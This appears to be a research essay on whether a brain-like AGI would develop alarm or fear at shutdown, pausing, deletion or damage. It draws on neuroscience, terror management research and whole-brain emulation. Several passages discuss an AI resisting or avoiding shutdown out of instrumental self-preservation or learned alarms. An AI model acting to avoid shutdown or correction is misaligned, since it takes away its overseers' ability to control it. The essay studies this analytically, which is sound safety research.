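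Pure nitrogen is a danger that gives no cue, but our ancestors rarely encountered it, so our lack of an alarm for it does not show that evolution could not have built one. Miller is right that a mechanism may exist even if we cannot imagine it. But Turner has identified specific information that the genes seem to lack, and Miller does not explain how development would supply it for an abstract idea.

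### Signals from inside the body

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thinks Turner gave too little weight to the body's older control systems. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits that regulated their internal state, avoided danger and drove them to look for food. In Kulveit's account, the newer parts of the brain sense the state of these systems, which is called interoception, and learn to predict it. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off the older chemistry of fear because the brain learned its concept of such a person partly by predicting that chemistry. The concept is connected to the body from the start, so the genes don't have to specify where it is in the brain.

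Turner conceded that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts. There is some evidence that it extends to threats people have only heard about, since volunteers sweat at a picture after being told it will come with a shock. Learned predictors explain that result equally well. The two accounts are similar, because in both a bodily signal trains the part of the brain that learns.

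Death is a harder case because the body has no signal for being dead. It has signals for what often precedes death, such as pain, air hunger and thirst. Kulveit's mechanism could therefore make the idea of dying frightening, and the idea of death might become frightening by association. It is less clear how the thought of painlessly ceasing to exist would become frightening.

### Crude detectors and the loss of control

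Jacob Cannell, who writes about the brain and AI, proposed a general solution called proxy matching. A simple hardwired circuit detects something that usually accompanies the intended target early in life. Learned circuits active at the same time become connected to the innate response and eventually replace the detector. His main example is the gosling that learns to follow its mother. The theory predicts characteristic mistakes, and goslings do sometimes imprint on people or boots. Turner replied that imprinting only requires the genes to have access to the senses, so the example does not show that they can locate an abstract concept.

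In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes sketches a similar process by which young children might come to fear strangers. He assumes that the brainstem can roughly detect a nearby adult by sight, sound and smell, and that this causes fear by default. If the child's learned predictors forecast comfort, the brainstem accepts the forecast and the fear does not occur. A new adult therefore frightens the child at first. If the adult stays, plays and does no harm, the child relaxes, and the predictors learn to forecast relaxation when that adult next appears. The child ends up afraid of strangers without a hardwired concept of a stranger. Byrnes offers this as an exercise in thinking about such circuits, and is not sure that children work this way.

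A similar process for death would need a cue that is usually present when a child thinks about death and usually absent otherwise. Other people's distress is one candidate. Byrnes thinks noticing another person's feeling briefly activates some of the same predictors as having that feeling. A child at a funeral might learn to fear death this way, but the fear would then depend on how the adults behaved.

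Cannell does not use proxy matching to explain the fear of death itself. He thinks people have innate fears of some common causes of early death, such as heights, and learn about death in general from other people. The idea then terrifies them because they have a built-in drive for empowerment, meaning the ability to affect what happens next. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv gave empowerment a mathematical definition in 2005:

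empowerment = max I(A; S)

Here A is the agent's action, S is what it senses afterwards, and I is the information, in bits, that the action gives about S. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If eight actions reliably lead to eight different results, empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If they lead to only two results, it is 1 bit. For a dead agent, every action would lead to the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1, or zero, the lowest possible value.

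This account explains why small children, who don't yet understand death, wander into deadly danger unless adults supervise them. But it assumes that the brain calculates something like empowerment, which nobody has established. Dreamless sleep also reduces empowerment to almost nothing, yet people look forward to it, so the drive would have to take account of empowerment after waking. And a low score need not cause alarm, since someone can judge an outcome to be the worst possible without their heart beating faster.

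A critic of the idea that genes can pick out the concept of death offered a simpler explanation. He said he would strongly object to his arm turning into a balloon animal, although evolution never prepared him for it, because he can foresee that it would interfere with everything else he wants. People could object to death for the same reason. In a machine, this would be instrumental self-preservation.

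### Which disagreements are about facts

Turner, Cannell and Byrnes all doubt that people are born with a fear of death as an abstract idea. Byrnes adds that if such a fear existed, it would have to work indirectly, presumably through learning. Kulveit is unsure whether the mechanism he proposes counts as direct or indirect, and Miller dislikes the term "hardwired". Much of the dispute is therefore about whether to call a fear hardwired if nearly everyone develops it from normal genes and experience.

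The choice of word hardly matters for predicting how people behave, but it matters more for a machine, because a brain-like AGI might have the innate circuits without a human childhood. It might never be ill, see a relative die or sense its own heartbeat. If the human fear of death depends on such experiences, copying the circuits would not be enough to reproduce it.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Kulveit thinks that bodily signals give the genes access to many concepts that matter for survival, while Turner expects the genes to have access to very few. Cannell thinks a fear of death requires a built-in drive for control, while the balloon-animal argument requires only foresight and some other goals. Another commenter suggested testing whether a genetic change could alter one attitude, such as the desire for power, and nothing else. A positive result would show that genes can control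 a concept precisely, even if indirectly. The commenter acknowledged that it would be hard to verify that the change had no other effects.

### How children learn what death is

Psychologists usually divide the mature concept of death into at least three parts. Irreversibility means the dead cannot come back to life. Universality means every living thing dies, including oneself. Loss of function means a dead body no longer moves, feels or thinks. Mark Speece and Sandor Brent reviewed the research in 1984 and concluded that most children come to understand all three between five and seven years old. Younger children often describe death as a kind of sleep or a journey, or think medicine could reverse it. Some expect death to happen only to other people.

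Children understand part of this earlier. In a 2005 study, Clark Barrett and Tanya Behne asked children aged three to five what sleeping and dead animals and people could do. Some of the children lived in Germany, and others were Shuar, an indigenous people of Ecuador. By age four, children in both places judged that the dead could no longer act, but did not say the same of the sleeping. Barrett and Behne took the matching age in two very different cultures as a sign of an evolved ability to tell the living from the dead.

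This is some of the best evidence for Miller's view that development can reliably produce knowledge about death. But the evidence concerns a practical judgement about other creatures, such as whether an animal might still bite. The children did not have to think about their own deaths, and the study did not measure fear.

Children seem to find it particularly hard to apply loss of function to the mind. Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund (2004) showed children a puppet play in which an alligator ate a mouse. The children were more willing to say that the mouse no longer needed food than that it no longer loved its mother. A hardwired detector for the concept of death would have to find a concept that children develop over several years and that changes during that time.

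If such a detector existed, children should fear death more as they come to understand it. Slaughter and Griffiths (2007) interviewed 90 children aged four to eight about what death is and how much it frightened them. Children with a more mature understanding were less afraid, even after the researchers allowed for age and general anxiety.

This counts against a detector that starts working as soon as the concept forms, though the study measured a correlation at one point in time. The younger children may have been afraid of something other than death itself. A child who thinks that dead people lie awake underground is imagining darkness, loneliness and not being able to breathe, and existing fears could attach to all of these. The finding also doesn't exclude an innate fear that appears later, as sexual interest does at puberty.

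### Dying and being dead

Epicurus argued that death should not concern us, because when it comes we no longer exist. His argument applies to being dead but not to dying, which can hurt. In 1969 the psychologists Lora-Jean Collett and David Lester published a questionnaire that measures the two fears separately, both for oneself and for other people. In a later version, the questions about one's own dying mention pain, physical decline and loss of control, while those about being dead mention the shortness of life and never experiencing anything again. The two scores are correlated, but people can score high on one and low on the other. Students have often reported more fear of dying than of being dead.

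Fear of dying is the easier of the two to explain, because a predictor can learn it from the innate alarms for pain and suffocation. Children's fears show a similar pattern. When the psychologist Thomas Ollendick gave children a list of 80 possible fears, they rated being hit by a car and not being able to breathe among the highest.

But many people also say that they fear being dead. Some may be imagining it as an experience. One item on Collett and Lester's questionnaire refers to the total isolation of death, although a person who no longer exists cannot feel isolated. Others seem to object to what they would lose. In 1961 James Diggory and Doreen Rothman asked more than 500 people which consequences of their own death they considered worst. The grief of their relatives and friends and the end of their plans ranked near the top, while what might happen to their bodies ranked near the bottom.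 These answers fit the idea that death is bad because it interferes with other things people care about.

Someone can tick "very afraid" on a questionnaire about death while their body remains calm. To find out whether the thought of death triggers a threat response, researchers have to measure people's physical reactions to it.

### Terror management theory

Terror management theory, an influential theory in social psychology, holds that the knowledge of death produces terror and that people spend much of their lives keeping it under control. Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed the theory in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. As *Prosocial Behaviors Following Mortality Salience* summarises it, people have an innate desire to preserve life but know that they will die, and they protect themselves from the resulting anxiety by holding on to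 shared cultural beliefs and to their self-esteem. An early paper, *Evidence for Terror Management Theory II* (Greenberg, Solomon and colleagues, 1990), tested whether reminders of death change how people react to those who support or threaten their beliefs.

The theory does not require a hardwired concept of death, because it attributes terror to an innate self-preservation instinct combined with learned knowledge of death. But it doesn't explain how the two combine, which is the problem Turner raised.

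In the standard experiment, some volunteers write about how the thought of their own death makes them feel, and what they think will happen to them as they die and afterwards. Others write about watching television or about dental pain. After a short unrelated task, American volunteers read one essay that praises the United States and one that criticises it, then rate the essays and their writers. The theory predicts that people who have written about death will prefer the pro-American writer more strongly, an effect psychologists call worldview defence.

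Terror management researchers long maintained, surprisingly, that writing about death did not make people feel worse. *Psychological Defense in Anticipation of Anxiety* proposed that people defend their worldview to prevent anxiety before they feel it. In that study, volunteers took a placebo. Writing about death increased worldview defence in those who believed the pill would improve their memory, but not in those who believed it would block anxiety.

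Later studies found that the task did cause some unpleasant feelings. Lambert, Eadeh and colleagues (2014) reported in *Toward a Greater Understanding of the Emotional Dynamics of the Mortality Salience* that it increased fear, which broader measures of mood had tended to miss. Abeyta, Juhl and Routledge (2014) found that it raised anxiety about death only after a delay, and only in people with low self-esteem.

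These measures depend on what people say about their feelings. Poppelaars, Klackl and colleagues (2020), in *Reflecting on Existential Threats Elicits Self-Reported Negative Affect but No Physiological Arousal*, also recorded bodily responses. They asked each of 171 students in Austria to sit still and think about one topic for three minutes. Thirty thought about their own death and 28 about watching television. The rest thought about being unfree, powerless or uncertain, or about having to give a speech.

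The students who thought about death felt worse afterwards than those who thought about television. But they did not rate themselves as more aroused, and the researchers found no significant difference in sweating or breathing. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, and students said they had kept to their subject only about 69 per cent of the time on average. Earlier experiments had also mostly found no difference between bodily responses to thinking about death and to thinking about an exam, eating or dental pain.

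By contrast, people do sweat when they expect a mild electric shock. But the shock is seconds away, while death is probably decades away for a healthy student. A person who expected to die that evening might well react differently, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to imminent death. It does suggest that the thought of death alone is not enough to set off a strong alarm.

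### The attempt in 21 laboratories

Many published experiments reported worldview defence, but a large attempt to repeat one of the best known did not find it. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories repeated an experiment from a 1994 paper by Greenberg and colleagues, testing more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories, chosen at random, followed a procedure that the organisers had developed with advice from several of the original researchers. The others designed their own version from the published description, without expert help. The organisers wanted to find out whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, but they could not tell because neither group of laboratories found the effect.

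The final analysis, published in 2022, included 1,550 people from 17 laboratories. Lakens (2022) reports an average effect of g = 0.07, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17. Hedges' g is on nearly the same scale as Cohen's d, so even the top of that range would be a small effect. Lakens, a specialist in research methods, thinks the finding should be a standard example of one that does not replicate.

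Defenders of the theory had two main objections. The laboratories ran the study between September 2016 and May 2017, and at least one of the original researchers had said that they would not run it then. Donald Trump's election fell during that period and might have changed how Americans reacted to essays about their country. In 2020, Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski raised the second objection, that the organisers' published plan had called for at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction.

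In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data under both sets of rules and many others. They calculated Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The table compares the hypothesis of no effect with the hypothesis that every laboratory has the same positive effect.

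| People included | Number | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| All usable data | 2,211 | 10.3 for no effect |
| Defenders' rules, everyone | 699 | 2.2 for no effect |
| Defenders' rules, white and US-born | 378 | 1.06 for an effect |
| Defenders' rules, also strongly identifying as American | 225 | 1.29 for an effect |

The restrictions are partly justified, because reading criticism of the United States should bother people most if they identify with the country. But the strictest version keeps only about a tenth of the data. Of 45 different ways of choosing the data, only two favoured an effect, and their Bayes factors of 1.5 and 1.7 are so close to 1 that they are almost no evidence either way. The defenders have shown that the result for their preferred group is uncertain, but they haven't shown that the effect exists.

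Research on related effects has similar problems. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results on whether reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was g = 0.34, but corrections for selective publication and flexible analysis gave estimates from −0.36 to 0.15. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reported more failed replications.

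Reminders of death make people think about it at least a little more. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested about 3,400 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The students wrote about death or dental pain, and many of them then filled in missing letters in words. "COFF _ _", for example, can become "coffee" or "coffin". Out of six possible death-related words, students who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more than those who had written about dental pain. The effect was stronger immediately after the writing than after a delay. This contradicts the usual claim of terror management theory that people suppress thoughts of death at first and that these thoughts come to mind more easily later. The students took part during the Covid-19 pandemic, when death may already have been on their minds.

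The failed replications count against the claim that people respond to reminders of death by defending their culture. They do not show that people are unafraid of dying, or test the theory's starting point, an innate desire to preserve life. Evolution could have produced self-preserving behaviour without that general desire. An animal that avoids injury, flees predators, eats when hungry and fights for air will usually stay alive, even if it has no idea that it can die.

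## What would fire at shutdown, pausing, deletion and damage

An alarm in a brain-like AGI could respond to a shutdown by a direct route or a learned one. On the direct route, the shutdown produces the physical cue that the alarm detects, as a blocked airway produces a rise in carbon dioxide. This works the first time and requires no understanding. On the learned route, a predictor forecasts the alarm from the shutdown, a notice announcing it, or a related idea, which requires earlier experience in which an alarm actually fired.

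Any prediction about either route is an inference that depends on which alarms the machine has. Two hypothetical brain-like AGIs can serve as examples. The first is an emulated human brain, a software copy of a particular person's brain connected to a simulated body. It has all the human alarms, including those for pain and suffocation. Engineers designed the second from scratch and gave it a robot body and only three innate alarms, for overheating, low power and physical damage.

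### Why an emulated brain needs a body

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the author's style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. Such a model might write "I can't breathe" because the author would have written it, whereas an emulation would have a copy of the circuit that responds to carbon dioxide.

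Nobody was close to emulating a person when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote. Researchers had mapped every connection in the nervous systems of a worm and a fruit fly, but only about a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Most models also left out neuromodulation, the action of chemicals such as noradrenaline that change how whole circuits behave. An emulation without it might still detect threats normally but respond to them in unusual ways.

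An emulated brain doesn't need oxygen or food. But Linssen and Lemmens (2016) point out in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety* that much of the human brain deals with the body, and they doubt that the rest could work without those parts. They therefore distinguish the substrate, the computer running the emulation, from the body that the emulated person perceives, which could be a robot or another piece of software.

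In Sandberg and Bostrom's plan, a body model turns nerve signals into movements and events in the surroundings into nerve signals, and tracks any bodily state that affects the brain. The body model could be fairly crude. A simple model of blood oxygen might be enough to make the emulated person feel exertion. Excessive force or heat on the simulated skin would activate the pain receptors, but programmers might leave out the pain of inflammation.

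The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg told Gizmodo that hormones would be easy to simulate, because most change over seconds or minutes. It is harder to find out what makes the body produce them. He also thinks that leaving out the fluttering of a nervous stomach would change how fear feels, because the fluttering carries the signal to parts of the brain that have not yet registered the fear. So a programmer could weaken an alarm without changing the brain, by leaving out part of the body's reaction. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* warns that a copied brain may behave in unintended ways if it receives different inputs from the original.

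### What a missing breathing signal might do

Breathing is probably the riskiest input to get wrong. *Rethinking dyspnea in pulmonary rehabilitation* (Lagravinese, Castellana and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory in which the brain compares its command to breathe with the signals returning from the body. Air hunger arises when the urge to breathe increases and breathing cannot increase enough to satisfy it. Signals from the expanding lungs relieve it. According to *Methods and Applications in Respiratory Physiology*, they do so even when a machine inflates the lungs.

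*Interactions Between Dyspnea and the Brain Processing of Nociceptive Stimuli* describes a way to create the mismatch on purpose. A ventilator breathed for the volunteers at a fixed rate and depth. The researchers supplied plenty of oxygen and added carbon dioxide until the volunteers rated their discomfort at 50 to 60 per cent of the maximum. The carbon dioxide increased the volunteers' drive to breathe, but the ventilator did not give them more air.

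If the programmers of an emulation left out all breathing signals and the software treated each missing signal as zero, the carbon dioxide sensors would be silent. These sensors fire more as the gas builds up, so their silence would resemble very low carbon dioxide and would reduce the urge to breathe. The emulated person might then resemble people with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, who are insensitive to carbon dioxide. *fMRI studies evaluating central respiratory control in humans* mentions one patient with the syndrome whose brainstem and frontal cortex were more closely coupled when the patient breathed unaided. On a ventilator, the patient did better at tasks that require planning and control. This is a single case, but it suggests that an emulation without automatic breathing might have to use some of its attention to breathe.

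Stretch sensors in the lungs fire as the lungs fill, so a missing stretch signal would resemble lungs that never fill. If the programmers supplied a normal carbon dioxide signal but forgot the stretch signal, the brain would keep sending commands to breathe and get no sign that the lungs had filled. According to the theory that Lagravinese and colleagues describe, this could cause air hunger for as long as the emulation ran. The theory is based on people who have lungs, and nobody knows how strong the effect would be in an emulation. To fix the problem, the programmers would need to send both signals in step with the brain's commands to breathe.

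*A Closed-Loop Model of the Respiratory System* connected simulated breathing circuits to simulated lungs and gradually raised the carbon dioxide in the inhaled air from 0 to 10 per cent. A version without feedback from the lungs began to push air out actively at 1.2 per cent and did so with every breath at 7 per cent. The model simulates the control of breathing but not the distress, but it shows that a software circuit can respond to a software cue.

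### Six events

If the emulation received the right bodily signals, its suffocation alarm would not fire in normal operation. The table shows which events would produce a cue in each machine, and what the learned route would need.

| Event | Cue in the emulated brain | Cue in the designed AGI | What the learned route would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced orderly shutdown | None, if brain and body stop together | None | An earlier link between shutdown and an alarm |
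| Sudden power loss | None | Low power if a battery runs down, none if the supply fails at once | Warning signs beforehand |
| Pause, then resumption | None during the pause, perhaps a fright afterwards | None during the pause, perhaps low power afterwards | An alarm just before the pause or just after it |
| Deletion of one copy while others run | None | None | News of the deletion, and a link carried over from another event |
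| Deletion of every copy | None | None | Advance notice, and a link carried over from another event |
| Blow to a robot body | Pain, if the robot's sensors feed the body model | Physical damage | Signs that a blow is coming, after earlier blows |

An orderly shutdown would not itself set off the alarms in either the emulation or the designed AGI, even if the operators never meant to start the machine again. When a person suffocates, carbon dioxide builds up while the brain is still working. In the emulation, the simulated blood and neurons stop at the same moment, so there is no such buildup for the neurons to detect. The designed AGI stops with a charged battery and undamaged joints.

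The order in which the operators stop the emulation's programs could matter. If they stopped the body a minute before the brain, the brain would spend that minute sending breathing signals to lungs that weren't moving, which might cause real air hunger. An operator could easily mistake this distress for a fear of being shut down, although the same thing would happen if the body program crashed when no shutdown was planned.

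A low-power alarm would respond to a battery that ran down over an hour, but a machine with no battery would probably stop before any circuit could respond if someone unplugged it. Simple machines already have something like this alarm. In *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?*, Robert Fisher observes that his vacuum cleaner returns to its charging station without any sign of panic. The emulated brain would have less protection because its hunger depends on simulated food, not the computer's power supply, so the power could fail while the emulated person felt full.

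During a pause no detector is running, so no alarm can fire, even if the pause lasts a year. If the machine resumes from an exact saved state, it may not detect that any time has passed until it sees a clock or notices a change in the room. Alarms could fire at that point. A person who was across the room before the pause might now be right in front of the camera. That might startle the emulation, although a sudden jump in apparent size differs from the smooth growth that makes mice flee. If the robot's battery drained on standby, the designed AGI's low-power alarm might go off as soon as it resumed.

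Deleting one copy changes nothing inside the others unless the designers have connected them. Fisher suggests building an AI as many copies that pool their experiences and count as one individual, so that losing one would not be threatening. But if a low battery set off an alarm in one copy shortly before the operators deleted it, and that copy had already shared what its predictors learned, the others might come to forecast the alarm from the events that lead up to a deletion.

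Linssen and Lemmens say that an emulated person dies only when the running model stops irreversibly, for instance because its data are lost. They quote Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the system can erase an emulation. Erasing the saved copies does not strain a joint, drain a battery or raise the level of a simulated gas, so for both machines deletion resembles breathing pure nitrogen, a danger without the cue that sets off the alarm. Wiping the memory of a running emulation piece by piece might disturb an alarm circuit and set it off, but the alarm would then be responding to a malfunction.

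A blow to the robot is the only event in the table that would reliably produce a cue in both machines, and it may be the least dangerous. If the robot receives its commands by radio from a computer elsewhere, someone could crush it without harming the AGI, but the alarm would still fire. Linssen and Lemmens describe a demonstration in which people steered a mobile robot and saw through its camera. When someone threatened the robot, for example by holding it over a cliff, the operators' skin reacted as it would if their own bodies were in danger, though they presumably knew they were safe. The claim comes from a popular book published in 1998, so the two reactions may be less alike than it suggests.

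Fisher would like an AI to value its mind highly and its body only modestly. Innate alarms for pain and damage would tend to make it value its body more.

### A notice that comes to forecast a low battery

The learned route could attach one of these alarms to shutdown by coincidence. Suppose the designed AGI works in a warehouse and its battery runs low on three different shifts. Each time, it receives a notice that it is about to shut down, and a few seconds later its low-power alarm fires. The operators then save its state, recharge it and start it again. The low battery triggers the alarm, but the thought of the coming shutdown is still active when the alarm fires.

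After that, the operators shut the machine down three times for maintenance, with the same notice and a full battery. The alarm counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and the predictor corrects half of its error each time. For simplicity, we treat the notice as the only active signal and ignore, for now, anything the machine learns after it resumes.

| Shutdown | Battery | Forecast afterwards, override mode | Forecast afterwards, defer mode |
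|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Low | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Low | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | Full | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 5 | Full | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| 6 | Full | 0.11 | 0.88 |

During the first three shutdowns, the battery is low and the hardwired circuit overrides the predictor in both columns, so the forecasts are the same. In the override column, the circuit also overrides the predictor when the battery is full. It sets the response to zero, and the forecast halves each time. In the defer column, the circuit uses the forecast as the response when the battery is full, so the predictor has no error to learn from.

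In defer mode, the machine would therefore react to every maintenance notice almost as if its battery were empty. It might put down a box and drive to the charging station even though its battery was full. The low-power alarm would still be causing this behavior, though to an onlooker the machine would seem to be trying to escape shutdown.

Even in defer mode, a harmless shutdown could correct the forecast, depending on how the operators restart the machine. If it resumes with exactly the activity it had when it stopped, the thought of shutdown is still active. Once the machine finds that it is running normally, the forecast drops, and the drop corrects the earlier forecast. If it restarts with its learned weights but none of its earlier activity, the thought of shutdown is gone and the predictor has nothing to correct.

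A real machine would also have other signals to learn from. If it could read its own battery gauge, it might already expect the alarm, and would then learn only a weak link between the notice and the alarm. The link would form most easily if the notice were the machine's only warning. The machine would lose whatever it learned from the alarm if the operators later restored a state saved before the alarm fired.

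### Learning from a pause but not from deletion

A machine can learn from a pause by comparing the outcome with its forecast once it resumes. It never resumes after deletion, so any alarm it has at the prospect of being deleted must come from something else it has experienced or learned about.

Restoring a machine from an old backup falls between a pause and a deletion. Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations could have "partial deaths", which seem less bad than ordinary deaths because the person loses only the memories since the last backup. Linssen and Lemmens add that the older the backup, the more the person loses, so death becomes a matter of degree.

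The restored machine also loses whatever its predictors learned after the backup. Suppose the operators back up an emulation on Monday. On Thursday its robot body falls painfully down a lift shaft, and just afterwards a fire destroys the computer running it. The restored version has Monday's predictors, so it fears lift shafts no more than it did on Monday, although someone can tell it what happened.

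In the warehouse example, alarm at the shutdown notice could spread to deletion. Suppose a deletion notice shares six of the shutdown notice's ten equally weighted concepts, such as stopping and being under the operators' control. It would then produce a forecast of about 0.53, even though nobody has ever deleted the machine.

Reassurance could spread in the same way. After the three maintenance shutdowns in override mode, the forecast for an ordinary notice is 0.11, so the forecast for a deletion notice would be only about 0.07. A machine that had resumed after hundreds of harmless pauses might be calm about deletion only because the two notices resemble each other, even if it knew that it would not resume this time.

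### Carrying an alarm over from human death

A machine could also learn about deletion by analogy with human death. A copy of an adult's brain would include the connections that the adult had formed between the idea of death and illness, pain, breathlessness or grief. If the adult would have tensed on hearing "you will die tonight", the copy might tense at "we will delete you tonight", provided it thought of deletion as death. Linssen and Lemmens mention that programmers might instead grow an emulation from a simulated fertilised egg. That emulation would have human alarms but would have to form such connections during its own life.

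They expect emulated people to remain anxious about death, because they would know that their hardware can fail and their data can disappear. They add that illness and the deaths of others would remind emulated people of death less often than they remind us. On Byrnes's theory, the thought of death would then also coincide with a bodily alarm less often. However, their argument relies on the work of Becker and the terror management researchers, and there is little evidence that merely thinking about death sets off a strong bodily response, even in people with ordinary bodies.

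Linssen and Lemmens also describe a virtual reality study in which researchers promised to store a digital likeness of each participant for future generations. When participants learned afterwards that the researchers would not keep the likenesses, they became so angry that the researchers stopped the study. People can apparently care about losing data that represent them, but these participants may have been angry about the deception, and anger at a broken promise is different from a threat response.

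The designed AGI would learn about death from people and their writing, some of which already compares switching off a machine with killing it. Fisher lists *Ex Machina*, *2001* and several other films in which an AI does terrible things to stay in existence, and one, *Bicentennial Man*, in which a robot welcomes death. He also argues that any AI able to plan could work out that it will eventually cease to exist, however many backups it has, but that it could fear this only if it also had feelings.

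The designed AGI would respond to the idea of death only if that idea shared something with an event that had triggered one of its own detectors. Knowing about death would not be enough to set off an alarm, just as knowing what the blue square meant did not make the patient S.P. sweat. The AGI has never been short of breath, but it may have had a damaged joint. It might connect its own damage with human injury, human injury with death, and death with deletion.

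A chain this long would probably weaken the alarm. If each step passed on half of the forecast, a forecast of 0.8 for damage would become 0.4 for human injury, 0.2 for human death and 0.1 for deletion. Nobody knows the true proportions, which would depend on how the machine's concepts overlapped. The chain could be shorter if the machine's predictors responded to people's distress, as Byrnes thinks ours do. Seeing a frightened person face death might then link death to an alarm without any thought of broken joints.

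A pause is less like death than the deletion of every copy is. Deletion has two of the main features of death, since the machine stops working and cannot start again. A paused machine also stops working, and more completely than a sleeping person, whose brain stays active and can respond to a noise. But it can start again, as a sleeper can wake. The emulated person would remember going to sleep and waking up unharmed thousands of times, so the idea of a pause might activate associations with rest as well as with death.

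Fisher asks why an AI would fear being turned off if it were confident of being booted up again. He suggests that any fear might instead be of a bad backup or of never being turned on again, and that the second fear depends largely on trust. He also notes that some young children are afraid of going to sleep in case they do not wake, so comparing shutdown to sleep would not calm every machine.

The machine might compare a shutdown to sleep if the notice says "we will pause you until Monday", and to death if it says "we are ending your operation", even if the operators press the same button and save the same files in both cases. The wording could affect a learned predictor, but not a detector that responds to a physical cue.

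### How to tell the routes apart

Researchers could not tell from the machine's behaviour alone which route was responsible, because a machine can have reasons to avoid shutdown even when no alarm fires. They would have to record the alarm itself, for instance the output of the low-power circuit or the emulated person's simulated heart rate. The machine's own reports of fear would be weak evidence, since it could have learned the words from a film.

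The simplest test is to stop the machine without giving it any way to know beforehand. If the alarm fires just before the recording ends, something in the shutdown is producing a cue. If the alarm fires only after a notice, the researchers could give the same notice in a code that the machine has not learned to read. If the alarm then does not fire, the original response came from a learned predictor.

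They could also hold the cue constant, by making the warehouse machine's battery gauge read full throughout or by keeping the emulation's carbon dioxide and lung signals normal. If the alarm still responded to the notice, it would be responding to a forecast. Switching off the predictor should then stop the alarm from responding to the notice, but not from responding to a battery that was actually low.

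Researchers could use saved copies to make a comparison that is impossible with animals. They could start one copy saved before the three low-battery shutdowns and one saved after, and give both the same notice. If only the later copy responded, the shutdowns would almost certainly be the cause, because the copies would otherwise be identical.

Finding out where an alarm at deletion came from would be harder. Vervoort's experiments, in which fear of the related drawings faded along with fear of the original one, suggest one approach. Researchers could give the machine harmless shutdowns until an ordinary shutdown notice no longer alarmed it, and then show it a deletion notice. If its alarm at deletion had also faded, that alarm had probably spread from the earlier shutdowns. If the alarm was as strong as before, they would have to look for another source, perhaps what the machine had learned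 about human death.

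## Leaving the alarms out

A shutdown notice can set off an alarm only if the machine has one. Designers could therefore avoid the problem by building a machine with no innate alarms. This would work only if the machine could be intelligent without them and had no other reason to resist being switched off.

### Which drives intelligence needs

In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes sorts the drives that a brain-like AGI might have into three categories.

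| Category | Byrnes's examples | Would a brain-like AGI have them? |
|---|---|---|
| Drives that intelligence requires | Curiosity, perhaps attention to people and language | Yes |
| Other human drives | Pain, hunger, disgust, fear of spiders, social instincts | Only if developers work out how to copy them and choose to do so |
| Drives that programmers invent | Raising a company's bank balance, inventing a better solar cell | Yes, unless someone persuades developers otherwise |

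A machine that starts with no knowledge hasn't yet learned that information is useful, so Byrnes expects it to need an innate reward for finding things out. Once it knew enough, it would look for information to help with its work even without that reward, so programmers could probably switch the curiosity drive off. With curiosity alone, it might study the shapes of clouds forever, so it may also need an innate drive to attend to human speech and activity. Newborn babies seem to have a similar drive to attend to faces and voices. Byrnes isn't sure what else intelligence requires.

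He expects developers to ignore the other human drives at first, because the drives are hard to copy and a capable machine could do without them. His evidence is mainly about social instincts. He notes that some sociopaths understand the world well and carry out elaborate plans, although their social instincts differ greatly from most people's. He also mentions S.M., who has general intelligence without a working amygdala. But he gives no separate argument that intelligence can develop without pain, and he needs one, because pain teaches children a good deal about what to avoid.

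### People born without pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Al-Hroub, Al-Salahat and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient with a mutation in SCN9A, a gene for a channel that pain-sensing nerve fibres use to send signals. In people with such mutations, these fibres can't send the brain signals about damage, so injuries don't set off the pain alarm.

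*Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* describes a Turkish boy with a mutation affecting the same gene. He walked at eight months, and at 18 months his comprehension and general development were normal. By then hot liquid had burned his face, neck and body, apparently without hurting him. He also bit himself and knocked his head, and he fractured his skull several times without feeling it. One of his mother's cousins also had painless fractures.

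Older children with the condition can also have normal intelligence and severe injuries. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) describes a 13-year-old boy with normal mental development whose mother took him to hospital with infected wounds on his toes. He had already lost one toe and the end of a finger.

Evidence about adults is scarcer, partly because some patients die young. James Cox and colleagues, who linked SCN9A to the condition in 2006, described a boy in northern Pakistan who performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof. By contrast, Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman whose mutations affect a different gene and leave her with almost no pain or anxiety, worked as a teacher and didn't learn she was unusual until her sixties.

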